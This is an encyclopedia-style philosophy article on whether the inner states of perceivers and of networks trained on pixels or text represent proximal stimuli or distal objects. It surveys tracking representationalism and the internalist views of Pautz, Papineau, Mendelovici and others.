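# Proximal and Distal Content in Models Trained on Pixels or Text

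## What are proximal and distal content?

The content of an inner state of a brain or machine is what the state represents, such as an approaching cab or the yellow of its paint. Content is proximal when it concerns the system's input or the immediate causes of that input, such as light at the eye, the numbers in an image file or a string of text. It is distal when it concerns something further back in the causal chain, such as a surface, an object or an event. The distinction comes from work on human and animal perception. It now matters for artificial neural networks too, because a network takes in only pixel values or text, but researchers often describe its inner states as representations of dogs, cities or dates.

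In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) calls the thing that carries content the vehicle. The vehicle might be a pattern of firing neurons in a brain, while in a network it is usually an activation, the list of numbers that a layer of units produces for a given input. A state misrepresents when it presents things as being a way they are not, as when someone takes a white wall to be red. What counts as a mistake therefore depends on the content.

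Machine learning researchers use "representation" more loosely, to mean roughly any internal encoding that a model can use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think this usage is harmless for engineering. They object only when people move from this usage to claims about what a model represents in the philosopher's sense, which is the sense used below.

### From a surface to an activation

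When a camera photographs a painted card, the card absorbs some of the light that falls on it and reflects the rest. The proportion it reflects is its reflectance, which many philosophers identify, at least to a first approximation, with its color. The intensity of the reflected light reaching the camera is its luminance. A sensor turns the light into raw measurements, and software turns the measurements into an image. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual steps. The software subtracts the sensor's baseline signal, repairs dead pixels, and works out full color at each point from a mosaic of single-color readings. It then applies white balance, converts to a standard color space, compresses the range of brightness, and applies a nonlinear curve called gamma. The result is a pixel value, normally one number each for red, green, and blue. A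 vision network multiplies and adds these numbers layer by layer, and the result at any layer is an activation.

White balance scales the three color channels to cancel the tint of the light, so that a gray card comes out gray under a yellowish lamp. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) describes this as a simulation of human color constancy (the tendency of a surface to look the same color when the light changes), in which an algorithm estimates the illumination and corrects the raw data. Exposure does something similar for brightness. *SEE* (2025) counts an exposure as accurate when the mean pixel intensity falls between 0.4 and 0.7 of the maximum, so the same room at noon and at dusk may yield two files with similar numbers. Gamma also distorts brightness, since halving the light lowers the pixel value by only about a quarter. Pixel value and luminance are therefore different links in the chain, and evidence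 that a network tracks one is not necessarily evidence that it tracks the other.

A small example is easier to handle if the camera has fixed settings and writes pixel values in proportion to luminance. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, imagines two adjacent surfaces, a white patch with a reflectance of 1 and a middle-gray patch with a reflectance of 0.5. The light has an intensity of 6, in arbitrary units, and later drops to 3. The luminance of each patch is a simple product:

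luminance = reflectance × illumination

| | Light of intensity 6 | Light of intensity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| White patch (reflectance 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Gray patch (reflectance 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 |

The formula leaves out haze, colored filters, glossy highlights and fluorescent paint. But it is accurate enough for matte surfaces that computer vision has long used a version of it. *Relighting from a Single Image* (2024) credits that version to Barrow and Tenenbaum.

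A luminance of 3 appears twice in the table, once for gray in bright light and once for white in dim light. A system that receives only that number cannot recover the surface. Even with illumination capped at 10, as Balthazar has it, any reflectance from 0.3 to 1 could produce a luminance of 3 under some light. He calls this an inverse projection problem. Engineers face it whenever they try to separate a photograph into surface and lighting, a task that *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) describes as inherently ill-posed.

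Suppose a vision network contains a unit that reaches a certain level of activation exactly when the luminance at one spot is 3. On a proximal reading, the activation represents a luminance of 3, while on a distal reading it represents a gray surface. When the gray patch is in bright light, the activation is correct on both readings. The same activation occurs when the white patch is in dim light. It is still correct if its content is proximal, because the luminance is 3, but it is mistaken if its content is distal, because it represents a white surface as gray. Nothing inside the network distinguishes the two readings, since the vehicle, the weights and the output are the same on both.

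The distality problem is to explain what makes one of these readings right. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, treats it as a basic fact that perceptual representations concern external objects and their properties, not light waves or retinal images. It is hard to explain why they do. The proximal reading is probably the natural one for the unit just described. The distal reading would be more tempting if a unit responded the same way to the gray patch at luminance 3 and at luminance 1.5, though philosophers disagree about how much such constancy proves.

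A state carries information about many links in the chain at once, so that information alone can't settle which link the state represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to a bright strip next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and if representing something only requires carrying information about it, the cell plausibly represents all three. Carrying information also doesn't distinguish accurate representations from errors. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, but, as Baker and colleagues point out, their inner states carry just as much information about the stimulus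 as anyone else's.

### From an event to an activation

The chain that leads to a language model is longer. Suppose a bridge collapses in a storm. A passerby sees it happen and writes a few sentences about it online. A company gathers the page along with many others, and a program cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model treats as units. (*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship".) Training on these sequences adjusts the model's weights. Months later, someone types a question about the bridge, the question is also cut into tokens, and the weights convert those tokens into an activation.

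*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) formalizes the same pipeline, in which human-authored content is turned into tokens, the tokens form a dataset, and the dataset is used to train a model. The paper's diagram also has an arrow for experience, which runs directly from people to the world and is not part of the model's route.

This chain is less direct than the camera's. When a network processes a photograph of a card, the card is among the causes of the present activation. When a language model processes a question about a bridge, the present cause is the prompt, which a person typed, and the bridge has an effect only through weights trained on older text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) considers the idea that a model's words refer because a historical line runs from an output token through the training data to a human use and finally to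 an object, and warns that this may make reference look too thin. The line is also loose because, as Williams notes, people constantly write about things that are absent, future, false or fictional. For example, a writer can easily describe the collapse of a bridge that a camera would record as intact.

Because text reaches a model through a witness and a description, language adds a middle candidate for content, which is what people say about the world. An activation might represent something about tokens (that "Warsaw" is likely to come next), something about Poland (that Warsaw is its capital), or something in between (that people say Warsaw is its capital). Floridi and colleagues seem to favor the middle candidate when they write that a model learns that humans say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, and does not learn that Paris is the capital. They aren't entirely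 consistent, since elsewhere in the same discussion they hold that the model's operations stay at the level of syntax and distributional patterns, which is closer to the proximal reading. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) defends a view close to the middle candidate, that language models mimic the simplified model of the world in human heads and not the world itself. The argument for more distal content is based on what prediction requires. According to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), an ideal predictor of text would simulate everything that goes into writing it, including the writer's mind and patterns in the physical world.

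These candidates are usually all true or all false, because people mostly say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and it is. Williams imagines a case in which some are true and others false. Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears of it, and nobody retrains the model, which keeps answering "Warsaw". The state behind that answer is now mistaken if it represents a fact about Poland, but still correct if it represents which token is likely to come next or what people say.

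A different example distinguishes the tokens in the training data from what people say. Suppose a faulty program copies a page with the misprint "the capital of Poland is Kraków" into a training set ten million times, and a model trained on that set answers "Kraków" when asked for the capital. The state behind this answer is accurate if it represents the token statistics in the training data, but wrong if it represents what people say, since almost everyone still says Warsaw.

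### Which link, and which causes at one link

The distality problem is distinct from the disjunction problem, which philosophers associate mainly with Jerry Fodor, though the two are easy to confuse. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, separate them with a belief-like state that is normally caused by dogs but sometimes by foxes at a distance. The disjunction problem is whether this state means "dog" or "dog or fox at a distance". If it means the disjunction, it is never false, and a theory that gives this result for every such state leaves no room for error. Dogs and distant foxes are at the same link of the causal chain, so the disjunction problem concerns how wide a class of causes to include at that link. The distality problem is whether the state means the dog or the retinal state that the dog causes, which is a later link.

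The two patches give an example of each problem. Choosing between "gray surface" and "gray surface in bright light or white surface in dim light" is a disjunction problem, because both describe the scene in front of the camera. Choosing between "gray surface" and "luminance of 3" is a distality problem, because they describe different links in the causal chain. The two problems are hard to keep apart because, given only these patches and these lights, the disjunctive content and the luminance content are true on exactly the same occasions, so no record of when the activation occurs could distinguish them. A theory might therefore rule out luminance and still be left with the disjunction, which is distal but allows no errors.

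### How the networks learn

Training matters because, on several theories, a state's content depends partly on the process that shaped it. Training typically starts with more or less random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce an error score, but different models use different scores.

An image classifier takes in a photograph and scores each label on a list. The error measures how far these scores are from the label a person gave the photograph. Self-supervised vision models don't use these labels. Some fill in patches that the training program has hidden, and the error is the difference between their output and the missing patches. Others learn by contrast, as training pushes the activations for matching inputs, such as two crops of one photograph or a photograph and its caption, closer together and those for mismatched inputs apart. A next-token predictor takes in text and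 assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and the error depends on the probability it gave the actual next token. Williams adds that many chatbots then go through another stage, in which reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training.

Models trained to predict hidden patches or next tokens are scored against the pixels or text itself. A class label is further removed from the input, but it records a person's judgment of what the picture shows, and a caption is itself a description. So the middle candidate, between proximal and distal content, can apply to image models as well as text models. A classifier's "dog" state might represent dogs, a kind of pixel pattern, or perhaps the sort of picture that annotators call a dog.

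### Why the choice matters to representationalism

Representationalism is the view that an experience's phenomenal character, or what it is like to have the experience, consists in what the experience represents and how. PhilPapers summarizes the purest versions as holding that phenomenal character either is representational content or cannot vary unless the content does. On this view, settling what a state represents also settles, wholly or in large part, what it would be like to be in that state.

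A person looks at the white patch in dim light and then at the gray patch in bright light, with enough of the surroundings in view to judge the lighting. The luminance is 3 both times, but the first patch looks white and the second looks gray. If the person's experience represented only the patch's luminance, a representationalist could not explain that difference. This is one reason the leading versions of representationalism appeal to distal properties such as surface color. Whether any artificial network has experiences is a separate question, but a network whose states represented only luminance or only tokens would lack the contents that, according to those versions, make up the experience of seeing gray.

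## Why would sensory character need distal properties?

When someone looks at a ripe tomato on a kitchen table, it looks red and round, and for a representationalist this sensory character consists in what the experience represents. Many representationalists also hold a tracking theory, on which a state represents a property by detecting it, or by varying with it under suitable conditions. Together the two views support an argument that experience needs distal content:

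1. The properties that an experience represents fix its sensory character.
2. In experiences like ours, those properties seem to belong to outer things, such as the tomato.
3. An experience represents a property by tracking it.
4. So an experience with a character like ours must track properties of outer things.

The first premise in Tye's *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism* means that experiences representing the same properties must be alike in character. The arrangement of those properties also matters, since seeing a red square beside a green triangle differs from seeing a red triangle beside a green square.

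Properties can seem to belong to external objects without belonging to them. Pautz (2020), in *Representationalism About Consciousness*, raises the possibility that external objects never had colors, and that brains evolved to present objects as colored because this helps us pick them out and remember them. The tracking premise excludes that possibility, since no state can track a property that nothing ever has. So someone who thinks color is an illusion could accept the first two premises but would have to reject the third.

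### Looking for the experience

The best-known support for the first two premises comes from Harman (1990). In his example, a woman called Eloise looks at a painting of a unicorn and can turn her attention from the unicorn to the paint that depicts it. Harman thinks she can't do anything similar when she looks at a tree. The colors she notices all seem to be colors of the tree and its surroundings, and she finds no "mental paint" that makes her experience an experience of a tree. He asks readers to try this themselves and predicts that they will find only features of the tree, including relational features it has "from here". Philosophers call this the transparency of experience.

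Tye claims that when we introspect during ordinary perception, we aren't aware of the experience or of any of its features. We can still know that we are having an experience of blue, he argues, just as a cook facing away from the oven can know from the timer that the muffins are done without being aware of the muffins. His test for being aware of a thing is whether the awareness lets someone at least ask "What's that?" about it. A perfectly camouflaged moth fails the test, and he thinks a visual experience does too.

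If the qualities that people notice don't belong to the experience, something else must explain why they notice them. Tye proposes that the experience represents these qualities and that they fix its character. He calls both claims plausible hypotheses, and neither follows from introspection alone. Averill and Gottlieb's *Two Theories of Transparency* likewise separates the supposed introspective fact from the claim about the nature of experience that philosophers infer from it.

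Some philosophers dispute the introspective fact as well. Amy Kind, whom Tye quotes, thinks that attending to an experience is hard but possible, much as a person can see a windowpane by tilting their head. Tye answers that experiences are like a perfectly transparent material, which nobody could see from any angle. This dispute is hard to settle because each side relies on what its members notice when they introspect. Kind can still agree that the tomato's red seems to be on the tomato, but her view threatens the first premise. If experiences have noticeable qualities of their own, the properties they represent may not fix all of their character.

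Tye also argues from attention. Someone who studies the sky to see whether its blue is slightly reddish is attending to the sky's color and also to the character of their own experience. Tye argues that if these were two qualities, one belonging to the sky and the other to the experience, the person could focus on one and ignore the other. Nobody can, so he concludes that there is only one quality, the color that the experience represents. A critic could reply that attention may be unable to separate two qualities that always occur together.

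Transparency is also compatible with a simpler account without representation, in which the red in the experience is just the red of the actual tomato. Philosophers usually reject that account because of hallucination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) compares a man who sees a tomato with another who hallucinates a similar one. Nothing in front of the second man is red, and presumably nothing in his brain is either. But a state can represent a property that nothing present has, as a false belief does. The two experiences can therefore share a character because they represent the same properties, though only one represents correctly.

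Pautz makes the same comparison with belief but notes a difference. When someone hallucinates a blue ball, a blue, round thing seems to be present, but someone who guesses with their eyes closed that a ball is there has no such impression. He also argues that a full account of what it is like to see a ball has to mention roundness, while a full description of a pattern of firing neurons does not. He concludes that the experience is something more than the neural pattern. Internalists deny that experiences are essentially related to any further objects or properties, as Papineau does in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*.

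### How Dretske, Tye and Lycan define representing

*Tracking representationalism* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2013) compares Fred Dretske's, Michael Tye's and William Lycan's versions of the theory. For Dretske, a state represents a property F if and only if it has the function of indicating F, and evolution gave experiences their functions. For Tye, a creature's state S represents that P exactly when, under optimal conditions, the creature would be in S if and only if P were the case, and because P was the case. Lycan takes a broadly evolutionary approach but doesn't settle on one definition.

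Both definitions leave room for error, which Tye illustrates with a car's speedometer. Under the conditions it was designed for, the speedometer reads 60 miles per hour if and only if, and because, the car is traveling at 60. If a mechanic disconnects the wheels and tests the instrument artificially, it may still read 60, which misrepresents the car's speed. Similarly, a visual state that red surfaces trigger under good conditions would still represent red if a red lamp shining on a white ball triggered it. Tye grants that this account of the senses may be too simple.

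Representing red in this way isn't enough for sensory character. Early stages of visual processing may represent red without the person being aware of anything, and thinking about red isn't like seeing it. Dretske and Tye therefore require that the representation also be nonconceptual and "poised" to affect thought. According to Bourget and Mendelovici, Dretske counts a content as nonconceptual if an innate representation carries it. Tye gives no precise account, but some of his remarks connect concepts with the ability to pick out the same property on different occasions. He seems to have in mind cases like seeing an exact shade of red and being unable to find it on a paint chart the next day.

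Tye and Dretske differ slightly over what makes a state poised. Tye requires that the state be in a position to affect beliefs, desires and other conceptual states, while Dretske requires that it have the function of supplying information to conceptual systems. Lycan instead thinks each sense has its own way of representing, which probably depends on the role its states play in the mind. On his view, content determines sensory character only within a single sense.

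Both definitions permit proximal content, because neither requires F to be any particular distance from the eye. An inner state could have the function of indicating a retinal pattern, and under optimal conditions a state could occur if and only if, and because, the retina was in a certain condition. The case against proximal content, at least for human experience, depends on how things look.

### Replacing the tomato with the stimulus

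Suppose the experience of the tomato represented a pattern of retinal stimulation, with the rest of the theory unchanged. The tomato reflects, say, 0.6 of the long-wavelength light that hits it. When that light has intensity 6, the luminance at long wavelengths is 3.6, and when a cloud halves the light, the luminance drops to 1.8. If the experience represented those values, the tomato's color should appear to change as much as the light does, and the tomato under the cloud should match a fruit half as reflective in the original light. But although the cloud makes the whole scene look dimmer, the tomato still looks red, not brown.

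A defender of retinal content could revise the theory to say that experience represents ratios of luminance. When the light on the table halves, the ratio between the tomato's luminance and the tablecloth's stays the same, so the tomato would look constant. The experience would still represent facts about the stimulus. So constancy refutes only those proximal theories on which a thing's apparent color depends on its own luminance alone.

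How light a surface looks is also hard to explain with simple luminance ratios. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, describes a 1970s experiment in which Alan Gilchrist changed the apparent depth of a piece of gray paper while its lighting and luminance stayed the same. The paper looked almost black when it seemed to lie in the same plane as a bright surface, and almost white when it seemed to lie in the plane of a dim one. A proximal theorist could still look for a more elaborate pattern that includes depth cues. Such a pattern probably exists, because the eyes supply most of what the brain knows about the scene. But the retinal images that make the paper look white may have little in common apart from the kind of surface they suggest.

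Hill gives two reasons for rejecting retinal content that would apply even if someone found the pattern. First, the things we see appear to be outside our bodies, at various distances, and representing the retina wouldn't explain this. A tomato half a meter away casts an image a couple of millimeters wide on the retina, but nothing in the experience seems to be that small or in that place. Second, animals need to find fruit and avoid predators. Hill thinks these needs shape what vision represents, and that a representation of the retina alone would have no immediate relevance to them.

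The biological reason seems weaker than the appeal to how things look. Hill himself thinks vision can guide action without representing objective sizes or distances, as long as the motor system has learned through practice to compensate. A retinal representation might guide action in the same way. The appeal to how things look is harder to answer because it concerns the sensory character the theory is supposed to explain.

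A theory on which the experience represented pixel values could predict that the tomato's color looks constant when the overall lighting changes, since a camera adjusts to the lighting, but not when a shadow covers half of the tomato. Scaling the whole picture doesn't remove the shadow, so the pixel values still fall sharply at its edge, and the theory predicts a tomato in two colors. The red also seems to belong to the tomato, but a pixel value belongs to an image file.

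Distal content has its own difficulty, which Bourget and Mendelovici call the mismatch problem. An experience of red plausibly tracks something like a disposition to reflect light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometers, but what it is like to see red seems nothing like such a disposition. A tracking theorist may reply that redness and the disposition are one property that people represent in two different ways, but Bourget and Mendelovici are skeptical. But the problem doesn't support proximal content, because retinal patterns and pixel values seem at least as unlike red.

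### Coins, shaded walls and blur

Some experiences seem to change with the stimulation even though the object stays the same. A round coin tilted away from the viewer looks elliptical in some sense, even to someone who can see that it is round. Hill cites a 2020 experiment in which Morales and colleagues asked people to pick out the true ellipse from a pair of objects. Participants took longer when the other object was a slanted circle than when it was a circle facing them, which suggests that the slanted circle looked somewhat like an ellipse. Critics have disputed this reading, but Hill finds the replies to them persuasive.

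Color and sharpness provide similar examples. A wall of uniform color looks lighter near a lamp and darker away from it, and taking off one's glasses changes what seeing is like without making the world itself seem fuzzy. If experiences represented only that the coin is round, that the wall is tan and that objects have edges in certain places, character would vary while the represented properties stayed the same, and the first premise would be false. A representationalist therefore has to find a further difference in content, and an obvious candidate is that experiences also represent stimulation.

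Bourget and Mendelovici describe several ways to avoid that answer for blur. Dretske thinks that a blurred experience represents its objects as fuzzy, so it is usually mistaken. Tye thinks it doesn't specify exactly where their contours are, and Allen thinks it represents them as having several contours. Bourget and Mendelovici add that blurred experiences always leave out some detail about the world, so their content differs from that of sharp ones whichever account is right. Tye's account best fits the fact that people with poor eyesight don't usually think the world is fuzzy. But all of these accounts take the content to be about the edges of objects, not the state of the eye.

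The simplest reply to the coin example is that experience also represents properties that things have relative to the viewer. Harman and Tye use this idea to explain why two identical trees at different distances can look the same size yet produce different experiences. Only the nearer tree is, as they put it, large from here. Lycan prefers two layers of content, one for objects in three-dimensional space and one for colored shapes in a two-dimensional space. The second layer is closer to a retinal image, although it needn't represent the retina.

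The shaded wall suggests that experience represents illumination as well as surface color. Hill likewise attributes to Frank Jackson and Alex Byrne the view that a tan wall looks dark brown because it is tan and in shadow. Being tan and being in shadow are both distal properties. Hill objects that the wall shares a look with a dark brown wall that is neither tan nor in shadow. Jackson and Byrne could answer that the two walls don't look entirely alike when the viewer can see how the light falls, and that when the viewer can't, the experience may misrepresent the tan wall as brown. This answer doesn't explain why the walls look partly alike.

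Hill thinks that experience represents appearance properties, which are properties that an outer thing has relative to a viewpoint. One such property is the visual angle, the angle that an object takes up at the eye. A person six feet tall takes up about 23 degrees at a distance of 15 feet and about 11 degrees at 30 feet. But as Hill notes, the farther of two such people looks much more than half as tall as the nearer one, so apparent size can't just be visual angle. It isn't objective height either, which one can calculate from the distance d and the angle A:

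height = 2d × tan(A/2)

The formula gives six feet at both distances, but the person at 30 feet looks a little smaller. Hill supposes that the visual system only partly corrects the angle for distance. He calls the resulting quantities Thouless sizes, after the psychologist R. H. Thouless, and extends the idea to shape and color. The shaded part of a wall would then look somewhat darker because the visual system only partly corrects for the lighting.

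Alternatively, experience might represent objective sizes and often get them wrong. Hill rejects this view because the errors would be nearly universal. He reports that when Jack Loomis asked people to match a line running away from them to a line running across their view, they made the receding line 50 to 90 percent longer than the other. Children in a study by Carl Granrud underestimated the size of objects 6.1 meters away by only 10 percent. Hill allows that a theory of representation might tolerate modest errors, so his argument relies mainly on large errors like those Loomis found.

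Appearance properties don't fit every tracking theory. Hill concedes that these properties vary with experiences but don't help cause them, while Tye's definition requires a state to occur because of what it represents. Appearance properties also blur the line between proximal and distal content. An object takes up a certain angle at a point in space whether or not an eye is there, so Hill counts visual angles as properties of outer things. By the same reasoning, a luminance of 3 at the eye is also a property of the gray patch, that of sending light of intensity 3 to that spot. Hill describes the inputs to vision as properties of outer objects relative to a viewpoint rather than as packets of light.

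If every stimulus counts as a property of an outer thing in this way, distal content is easy to have. It is more useful to ask how much a content changes when the light or viewpoint changes but the object stays the same. By that measure, human experience seems to fall between the stimulus and the object, and for the color of a tomato it is much closer to the object.

### A system with only proximal contents

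According to Dretske and Tye, a system has sensory character only if its states are poised to affect conceptual states, such as beliefs and desires, and some of its representations are nonconceptual. They would apply both conditions to a system whose states represent only pixel values, just as they would to one with distal contents.

If the system met both conditions, their definitions would give no reason to deny it a sensory character. But that character would be very different from ours, because it would consist of pixel values, with no red tomato seeming to be there. With fixed camera settings, dimming the light could change it as much as swapping the tomato for a duller fruit. Human vision may contain nothing similar, even in unusual cases like after-images. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, someone with a green after-image visually represents a green blob somewhere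 in the room.

Pautz claims that visual experience essentially involves the apparent presence of things with shapes. If he is right, there is reason to doubt that the system would have visual experience at all. The doubt isn't decisive, because an image file can contain a round region and the system might represent its roundness. But it would not represent a round object some distance away.

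## Could inner structure fix sensory character instead?

The argument for distal content assumes that an experience represents a property by tracking it. Internalists about experience think that a person's intrinsic properties, in practice the state of their brain, entirely fix what their experiences are like. Exact internal duplicates would then have the same experiences even if their surroundings differ and their brain states track different properties. Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, counts Ned Block, David Chalmers and David Papineau among the internalists and adds that neuroscientists typically agree with them. If internalists are right, a state could have the character of seeing red even if no red thing had ever affected it.

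Some internalists find it obvious that a brain in a vat with the same activity as a normal brain would have the same experiences. Pautz is an internalist but doesn't think such intuitions refute externalism. He relies on psychophysics and neuroscience instead.

### Similarity in the object and similarity in the brain

Pautz argues for internalism on the grounds that similarities among experiences often fail to match similarities among the external properties they track, and match similarities among brain states much better. Every difference in experience seems to come with a difference in the brain, but he points out that this alone is no evidence for internalism, because externalists also expect the brain to respond differently to different things.

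Pautz's color example, in *Naïve Realism and the Science of Sensory Consciousness*, involves a purple grape, a blue ball and a green leaf. The ball's color looks more like the grape's than the leaf's. But according to Pautz, the ball's reflectance is not more like the grape's, and if anything it is more like the leaf's. It should be more like the grape's if color experiences get their character entirely from the reflectances they represent. A 2009 brain scanning study by Brouwer and Heeger found that similar colors produce similar patterns of activity in V4, a visual area. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Bohon, Hermann and colleagues, 2016) reports that the responses of color-tuned cells in the corresponding region of monkeys formed a circle in the order of the color wheel. Pautz conjectures from such results that the V4 pattern for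 the ball is more like the grape's than the leaf's.

Smell provides a more striking mismatch. In Pautz's example, R-limonene and citral both smell of citrus and R-carvone smells of mint, yet R-limonene's structure is no closer to citral's than to R-carvone's. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* reports that molecules from five structural classes all smell musky, although their mirror images don't. Pautz cites a 2009 study in which Howard and colleagues scanned people smelling various odors, including his three chemicals. Activity in the posterior piriform cortex, part of the brain's smell system, followed perceived similarity even where chemical similarity did not.

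*Converging prefrontal pathways support associative and perceptual features of conditioned stimuli* reports a later experiment with 15 people that tested whether piriform activity carries information about an odor's perceived category. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the brain patterns for two odors from different categories, then tested it on two other odors from the same categories. It did better than chance in piriform cortex (t = 4.60, corrected p = 0.007). But odors in one category may share some chemistry, so the result supports only part of Pautz's case.

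His third example is the difference between the consonants in "da" and "ta", which depends on the delay between the release of air and the start of vocal cord vibration. When the delay increases gradually, listeners hear "da" until it reaches about 30 milliseconds, and then they suddenly hear "ta". The sound itself doesn't change abruptly at that point. Pautz cites a 2010 study by Chang that found a matching jump in activity in a part of the brain that processes speech.

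The match with the brain depends on which area researchers examine. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recorded from individual neurons while people identified and rated odors. According to *Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala*, their findings show that piriform neurons mainly encode chemical identity, while activity in the amygdala and hippocampus reflects how the odor seems to the person. For color, *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* notes that researchers can decode color from many visual areas but find an arrangement like that of perceived color only in V4.

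An externalist could therefore complain that internalists choose the brain area that best fits experience but allow only one way of comparing reflectances. The complaint has some force for color, since a different measure of similarity might fit experience better. It seems weaker for the consonants, since no obvious measure would produce a jump at 30 milliseconds.

Another reply is that similar experiences needn't have similar causes or grounds. *In Defense of the Armchair* makes a related point on behalf of naive realism, the view that perceptual experience consists in a direct relation to things in the world. It argues that the empirical case against naive realism needs non-empirical premises that naive realists already reject. Pautz grants that naive realists can coherently say that very different chemicals just happen to have similar smells. But they would need a great many such unexplained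 connections. They would also have to say that a sound's real quality changes at 30 milliseconds, not 25, and would have done so before any animal existed to hear it. These commitments seem to count heavily against naive realism, though they don't refute it.

### Papineau and Mendelovici on content

Internalists disagree about whether experience has distal content. Pautz thinks it does, because he takes apparent shapes to be essential to visual experience. On his view, if a brain formed by chance in an empty universe and had the same activity as the brain of someone seeing a tomato, it would represent roundness. But it would have no causal or historical link to round things that could explain how it does so. Pautz concludes that internalists must treat this kind of representation as irreducible, although brain states still determine which properties a person represents.

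Papineau (2023) avoids this result in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* by separating sensory character from content. He thinks an experience as of a yellow ball is in itself "representationally dumb". It represents a ball only because experiences of that type happen to correlate with certain conditions in the subject's environment. In a different environment, the same experience could represent something else or nothing at all. It would still have parts that behave like objects and properties. Papineau calls these quasi-objects and quasi-properties, and he thinks they have no essential connection to anything outside the mind.

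The view that inner structure fixes sensory character rejects the representationalist premise that the properties an experience represents fix its character. Papineau argues that having an experience is a concrete fact with causes and effects, while representing something involves a relation to an abstract item, such as a property or truth condition. He thinks such relations can't be causes, so having an experience can't be the same thing as representing. Pautz replies that he needn't treat representing as a relation to anything abstract, and that even such a relation could be a cause because it would depend on the brain. Papineau's argument is only as strong as his claim that these relations can't be causes, which he bases on the fact that science hasn't identified any that are.

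Pautz also objects to this view on the ground that an account of seeing a round thing has to mention roundness. Papineau answers with the example of an orange in front of a box. The box looks farther away, but few people would say that the part of their experience corresponding to the box is farther away. This is a good reason to deny that parts of experience have spatial properties. But Pautz says only that experiences represent such properties, as Papineau recognizes, so the example doesn't answer his objection.

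Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, agrees with Papineau that experiences are intrinsic and have no essential relation to worldly things. But she thinks they have contents in another sense, namely what the person experiences, or how things seem to them. In her example, a computer feeds signals to a brain in a vat, and the brain has an experience as of a yellow ball whenever the computer's registers are in a certain state. If content depends only on such correlations, the experience is usually correct. Mendelovici thinks the brain is clearly mistaken, because the world isn't the way it seems. Papineau shares the intuition but doesn't see what it would mean for the world to match an experience in her sense, unless the two resembled each other.

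Mendelovici's earlier paper, *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012), shows why someone might want to distinguish what a state represents from what it tracks. Mendelovici takes seriously the possibility, which Pautz also raises, that nothing has the colors we see. Even then, a driver whose car always looks red could find it in a parking lot by looking for red, because the mistake is the same every time. The driver's state would track something about the car but represent a color the car doesn't have. Tracking theories have trouble allowing this, since they normally determine a state's content by the conditions in which the state is useful.

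### Ruth and Swampy

Dalbey and Saad (2022) offer an externalist reply in *Internal constraints for phenomenal externalists*. In their example, Ruth sees a blueberry in good light and has an experience of blueness and roundness. In a distant galaxy, a quantum fluctuation produces Swampy, a cantaloupe-sized lump of gray matter that is already in a vat and in exactly the same state as Ruth's brain. Nothing near Swampy is blue, it perceives nothing round, and it has no history and belongs to no species. It will never have a body, and so many different bodies would suit it that we can't say it would respond to blue things if it had one.

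Dalbey and Saad think Swampy plausibly doesn't experience blueness or roundness, because it has no significant physical relation to either. Their view still allows Ruth to hallucinate a blueberry, because her brain states normally vary with blue and round things, or did so in her ancestors, and she keeps that connection when no blueberry is present.

They also ask where the opposite intuition, that Swampy and Ruth must have the same experience, could come from. It can't come from reason alone, they argue, because no physical description of a brain logically settles what experiences it has. It probably doesn't come from common sense either, because common sense places the blue on the berry. And if it comes from science, internalists should argue from the science, as Pautz does.

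Swampy is a weaker case against Papineau than against Pautz. The verdict depends on the claim that an experience like Ruth's must present blueness, a property of berries, and Papineau denies this. Dalbey and Saad acknowledge that an internalist can reply this way, though they find the reply hard to accept. Pautz agrees that the experience presents roundness, so he has to explain how Swampy represents it, and his explanation requires the irreducible relation.

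### Letting inner structure choose the shade

Dalbey and Saad accept much of Pautz's evidence and think it refutes simple tracking theories. They adapt his example of Maxwell, a human, and Mabel, who belongs to a similar species. To Maxwell, orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while red looks unmixed. Mabel has the same receptors in her eyes but different wiring behind them, so an orange chip puts her brain in the state that red produces in Maxwell. She says the chip's hue is unmixed and sorts the chip accordingly. But her state tracks orange, so a simple tracking theory predicts that the chip looks the same to her as it does to Maxwell.

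In humans, the structure of color experience matches both neural processing and the way people sort colors. Dalbey and Saad infer from this that, other things being equal, the chip looks unmixed to Mabel. A defender of tracking might refuse to extend a human regularity to another species, but a milder version of the mismatch probably occurs among humans, since people viewing a chip in ordinary light disagree about whether it is pure blue or slightly greenish.

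Dalbey and Saad propose that tracking and inner structure share the work. A subject has an experience as of a specific quality F exactly when they are in an inner state of the kind that can give rise to experience, and:

1. the state tracks a general quality D, such as color, of which F is a specific case; and
2. of all the specific cases of D, F is the one whose structure most closely matches the state's inner structure.

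Ruth's state might track color in general, while its inner structure picks out pure blue. If her brain had a slightly different structure, the same berry might look greenish blue.

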